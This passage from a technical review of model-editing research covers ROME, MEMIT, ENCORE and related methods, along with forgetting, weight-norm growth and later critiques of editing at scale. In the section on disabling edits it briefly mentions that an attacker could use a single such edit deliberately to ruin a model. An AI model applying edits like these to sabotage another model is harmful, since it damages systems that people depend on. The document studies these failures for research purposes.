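| ROME | Nearly all succeed until collapse | Slow loss, then nearly all lost | Gradual decline, then zero | About 100 to 1,000 |
| MEMIT | Most succeed until collapse | Slower loss than with ROME, then collapse | Steady on GPT-J, gradual decline on GPT-2 XL, then zero | About 1,400 on GPT-J, 4,000 on GPT-2 XL |
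| MEND | Soon fail | Nearly all lost within 100 edits | Zero within 100 edits | Under 100 |
| Further training of one layer | Nearly all succeed | Rapid loss | Gradual decline | No sudden collapse |

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME and erased only about a third as many earlier edits. But it broke GPT-J after roughly 1,400 edits made one at a time, while it had put 10,000 into the same model as a batch. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. Gupta and colleagues did not test repeated batches, which would be a more natural way to use MEMIT.

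The exact collapse points are less certain than the pattern. With ROME, they varied tenfold across four samples of facts, and each task score came from just 200 examples. Both models were small, even for 2024. Still, both phases appeared in every ROME run on both models, so an unlucky choice of facts is unlikely to explain the pattern.

The second phase is what machine learning researchers already called catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Gupta and colleagues believed they were the first to link it to model editing. The laboratory has since found severe forgetting with another training method, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*). This method needs less memory than standard training,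 but as the models improved at the new task, they lost a significant part of their earlier abilities. It also changed the weights by orders of magnitude more than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

### Why tests on single edits missed the problem

A single ROME edit can make a model collapse, even without accumulated damage from earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues took the edits that had coincided with a collapse and made each one first, on an untouched model, and the model still broke. They called these disabling edits, and found that one moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They also point out that an attacker could use one deliberately. With MEMIT, the edit at which the model collapsed did not break it when made first.

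Most earlier tests made one edit at a time, measured the result, and then started again from the original model. They could not reveal gradual forgetting, which builds up over many edits. They could have revealed disabling edits, since a single one is enough to ruin a model, but the usual measure of success does not detect them. It counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer has become more probable than the old one, so a model that responded to every prompt with "Paris" would pass the test for the Space Needle edit.

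Such a model would fail the check on similar subjects, but researchers generally reported that check as an average over many edits. In most samples, ROME made hundreds of edits before one disabled the model, so a few ruined models would barely change the average. Testing the edited model on ordinary language tasks would have exposed the damage immediately. Gupta and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had done so, though Gu and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of test around the same time.

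Meng and colleagues had already seen ROME's results deteriorate in 2022, when they compared it with MEMIT by applying it repeatedly to GPT-J. The decline began at 32 edits. They used this to argue for editing in batches and did not trace the decline edit by edit, so they did not find that a single edit could cause the collapse.

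## Why edited models break, and the proposed repairs

The forgetting experiments did not explain why a single ROME edit could ruin a model, or why models got worse even without such an edit. The laboratory looked for the causes in the calculation that ROME and MEMIT use to change the weights.

### One objective behind both methods

ROME and MEMIT both edit a matrix of weights that turns a subject's key into the value stored for it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that they share the objective of finding new weights that turn the new key into the new value while keeping the outputs for existing keys unchanged. ROME imposes the new value exactly, while MEMIT does so only approximately.

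For a single edit, ROME's solution is

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

W₀ is the matrix before the edit and W the matrix after it. The key k is a column of numbers, and kᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. The vector v is the value that would make the model give the new answer, so v − W₀k is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C summarises the keys whose outputs should not change. ROME computes it by multiplying each key in a large sample of Wikipedia text by its own transpose (the column times the row) and adding up the results. The inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change in directions that those keys use heavily. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that k produces exactly v.

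A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W₀ and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). The gap is (0, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The key now gives (1, 1), as intended. The vector (0, 1) is at right angles to the key and still gives (0, 1). But (1, 1) overlaps with the key, and its output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also rises from 1.41 to 1.73.

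Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli suspected that MEMIT's approximate storage might be damaging models. To test this, they built EMMET, which extends ROME's exact storage to batches of up to 10,000 edits. EMMET and MEMIT edited almost equally well, and in batches of 256 they did similar damage to Llama 2 7B on four language tasks. The researchers' explanation is that the key is already an average over many phrasings, so storing a value for it exactly gains little. However, they had to add a small constant to one of EMMET's matrices to keep the arithmetic stable. This made its edits slightly inexact too, so the test was not a strict comparison of exact and approximate storage. They concluded that methods based on this objective might be near their limit.

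### The error behind disabling edits

In January 2024, Gupta and colleagues called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two months later, in *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced these edits to an inconsistency in the method's original code. They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found a cluster with unusually large weight changes. ROME's equation did not account for these changes, so they checked how Meng and colleagues had programmed it.

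The equation uses the same key throughout, an average over versions of the prompt with random text added. The key appears four times in the equation. The code used this average in two of those places and the key for the plain prompt, k₀, in the other two:

(v − W₀k₀) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

With one key, the denominator behaves like a squared length and is always positive. With two different keys, it can be close to zero, which makes the change to the matrix very large. Suppose the plain prompt's key in the example above is (0.1, 1). The denominator is then 0.1, and the edited matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), with a norm of about 10 instead of 1.73. The edit passes the usual test of success because the plain prompt still produces exactly (1, 1), but the layer now multiplies the first number of every input by ten.

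The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. The researchers also tried p-ROME, which uses the plain prompt's key everywhere. They compared all three versions on GPT-J by making the same 5,000 edits, first each on a fresh copy of the model and then in sequence. The overall score combines how well the edits succeed, how well they carry over to paraphrases, and how well similar facts are preserved.

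| Version | Overall score, separate edits | Overall score, in sequence | Similar facts, separate edits | Similar facts, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | 89.3 | 57.5 | 75.8 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 92.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 91.4 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 52.6 |

The sudden collapse disappeared, and r-ROME's weight changes were orders of magnitude smaller. After 5,000 edits, the model still preferred the new answer for 97.9% of them, compared with 62.4% with the original code. But the correction did not stop the gradual damage. The score for similar facts fell by 21 points, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines after many edits.

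*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), by another group, found a further problem with the facts that had caused collapses. Consistent use of the averaged key kept the models intact, but the edits to these facts mostly failed when tested with the plain prompt. The example shows why. The correct edit changes the output for (0.1, 1) only from (0.1, 1) to (0.1, 1.1), because that vector hardly overlaps with the key. Adding random text to the test prompts raised success to between 91% and 100%, depending on the model, but the models recalled only 17% to 33% of these edits when the wording changed. Such facts are rare, so they barely affect r-ROME's averages.

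### Less preparation

The method requires calculating C before the first edit. To do this, Meng and colleagues ran about 44 million tokens through the model for each layer they edited, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics processor. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of this computation the method needs.

The formula requires the inverse of C, which exists only if the sampled keys cover every direction in their space. If they miss one, C is zero along it, and inverting C would mean dividing by zero. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers, so about 16,384 independent keys are enough in principle (MEMIT can work with one fewer, because the new fact adds a key). The original sample was about 2,700 times larger.

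Edits made with the minimum sample worked poorly. Some of the sampled keys were not independent, and for Llama 2 7B the matrix sometimes had no inverse. Twice the minimum matched the full calculation on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Llama 2 needed ten times the minimum, about 0.25% of the original sample, plus a small correction for batches of fewer than ten edits. So less than 0.3% of the original sample, or at most about 132,000 tokens, was enough for the models they tested, and the preparation took minutes. They recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule, which for GPT-J is just under 0.4% of the original sample.

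They did not test sequential editing or performance on other tasks. Both matter because the C term in the formula protects the rest of the model, and a rougher estimate of C could do damage that the editing scores don't measure.

### Overconfident edits and growing weights

Edited models still declined gradually after the code was corrected. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues identified two causes, one in each step of an edit, in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025).

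The search for the new value goes on too long. Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training, but 0.99 to facts edited with EMMET. The researchers propose stopping as soon as the new answer is the most probable one for every prompt used in the search. With EMMET, this lowered the average probability to 0.61 and cut the time per edit from 7.65 seconds to 1.86.

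The other cause is the growth shown in the two-dimensional example. After thousands of MEMIT edits, the norms of the edited matrices in Llama 3 had risen more than tenfold. AlphaEdit, a 2024 method from another group designed to keep changes out of the directions existing facts use, doubled them. A language model adds every layer's output to a running total, so layers that produce larger vectors have more influence on the result. The feed-forward part of layer 8 originally supplied about 1% of the combined size of these outputs. After 10,000 MEMIT edits it supplied almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%. Gupta and colleagues use the term "importance hacking" for edits that succeed partly by overriding the rest of the model, which is needed for everything else the model does.

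To limit the growth, they added a third term to MEMIT's objective, a penalty on how far the weights move. The solution becomes

W = W₀ + (V − W₀K) Kᵀ (λₚC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The columns of K and V are the keys and values of a whole batch, and I is the identity matrix. The number λₚ sets how strongly the method protects existing outputs, and λₙ how strongly it resists any change. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT with λₚ = 1 and λₙ = 0 turns the key into (1, 0.5), which is half of the intended change. Setting λₙ to 1 as well reduces the change to a third of what was intended. Raising λₙ therefore weakens each edit, but later edits also disturb it less.

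Combining early stopping with the penalty gives a method they named ENCORE. They used it to make 10,000 edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, the final scores were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Paraphrases | Similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

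The model's average score on six other tasks stayed close to its original level, and editing took 42% to 61% less time. The preprint's title described the editing as free of degradation. The published version is more cautiously titled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, and according to its abstract, degradation is substantially reduced.

The second description is more accurate. About one edit in nine had failed or disappeared by the end, and more than a fifth did not carry over to a paraphrase. The score for similar facts is worse than it looks because each check compares two answers, so a model that has lost its knowledge still scores about 50%, as the MEMIT row shows. Llama 2 7B scored about 83% on similar facts after a single MEMIT edit in the laboratory's earlier tests, but 60% after 10,000 edits with ENCORE. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE's overall score was barely above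 plain MEMIT's (74.6 against 74.2). The edits were also made in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times, which is a gentler test than 10,000 separate edits.

Later work supports the idea that growing norms do harm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that norms rose with every method tested, including ordinary fine-tuning confined to part of the model. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes tests of up to 20,877 edits made one at a time. Holding the norms near a reference level delayed the decline more than fourfold on average, and the researchers' own method was the only one tested that showed no clear degradation.

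It is less clear whether a penalty is the right remedy. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is calculated without accounting for earlier ones, but stays below a fixed limit if each edit is calculated so that the result matches a single large batch. Tests with 10,000 separate edits showed the same ordering. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* also shows an equivalence between one-time and sequential editing, and questions whether elaborate constraints are necessary. *More Edits, More Stable* attributes the stability of several recent methods to using information from past edits to calibrate new ones. Much of the gradual damage may therefore come from failing to account for earlier edits, which a norm penalty would address only indirectly.

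### Doubts about editing at scale

Neither a penalty nor better bookkeeping removes the overlap between facts. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) measured the angles between pairs of keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. An edit leaves other outputs unchanged when the keys are at right angles, and keys for general text were fairly close to that. Keys for the subjects of facts, which are the ones ROME and MEMIT edit, overlapped significantly more. Given this overlap, the loss of similar facts even with ENCORE is to be expected.

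Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, go further and call such overlap the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. They show that edits would be lossless without it, and they found it in every model they examined. "Fundamental" may be too strong, since correcting ROME's code and limiting norms both delayed failure a great deal without changing the overlap. But overlap probably does limit how many edits a model can take, because a space of 16,384 dimensions can hold at most 16,384 keys at right angles to one another, and a language model stores far more facts than that.

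The strongest evidence against editing as a way to keep models current comes from Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. The smallest of their eight batches covers less than three weeks and contains 26,790 items, over twice as many as ENCORE's longest run. Two standard alternatives did better than the editing methods they tested, which were ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT and WISE. One alternative was retrieval, which looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt, and the other was continued fine-tuning combined with merging the resulting models.

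Thomas Hartvigsen of the University of Virginia co-wrote both this study and the ENCORE paper, so the criticism comes partly from someone who works on editing. The comparison did not include ENCORE. Retrieval also has drawbacks, since it adds computation to each answer and works poorly for questions that require several facts. Still, on this evidence, someone with hundreds of thousands of facts to update would do better with retrieval or further training than with editing.

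The usual tests may also overstate how well editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examines the common practice of giving the model the correct earlier words of an answer when checking the later ones, which keeps an early mistake from affecting the rest. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, every method did worse, and the weakest methods dropped the most. The Berkeley scores can overstate success for a different reason, since a model can give "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle" and still write something else.

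The case for editing is stronger when there are few corrections to make. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a version of MEMIT on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA scored 76.2 on six general tasks after 500 edits, compared with 76.3 before, and the edits carried over to paraphrases much better than fine-tuning with a comparable limit on side effects. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead changes entries in a separate memory, which the model consults when it meets particular short sequences of words. The model kept over 96% of its general performance after 5,000 successive edits, but the method only works on models with such a memory.

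### How models use their layers

Editing methods depend on the finding that much of the computation for recalling a fact happens in the middle layers. Gupta and Anumanchipalli later examined what the other layers contribute. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with up to 8 billion weights. They used TunedLens, a set of small trained probes that convert the vector at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens.

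In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with about a third at the last. Around 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. In what Gupta and colleagues call "guess-then-refine", the model starts with common words while it has little context, then replaces them as later layers add information.

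This account could be wrong, because the guess might come from the probe rather than the model. The probes are trained to match the model's final output, and when a layer holds almost no information, the best a probe can do is predict common words. The researchers ran further checks on the probes to rule this out.

The researchers also checked their probe results on multiple-choice questions by intervening in the model. The probe results indicated that the model first moves the permitted answers (A, B, C and D, for example) to the top of its ranking, usually within the first half of its layers, and then chooses among them. The researchers took a vector from a model judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but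 answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch happened at about the depth the probe results had indicated.

When recalling a fact, models also used more layers for some tokens than for others. If an answer had several tokens, as "New York City" does, the first came near the top of the ranking at a much later layer than the rest, presumably because choosing the first word largely settles which answer the model will give. In ordinary text, function words and punctuation emerged at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. Detecting these easy cases might let a model skip its remaining layers and save computation.
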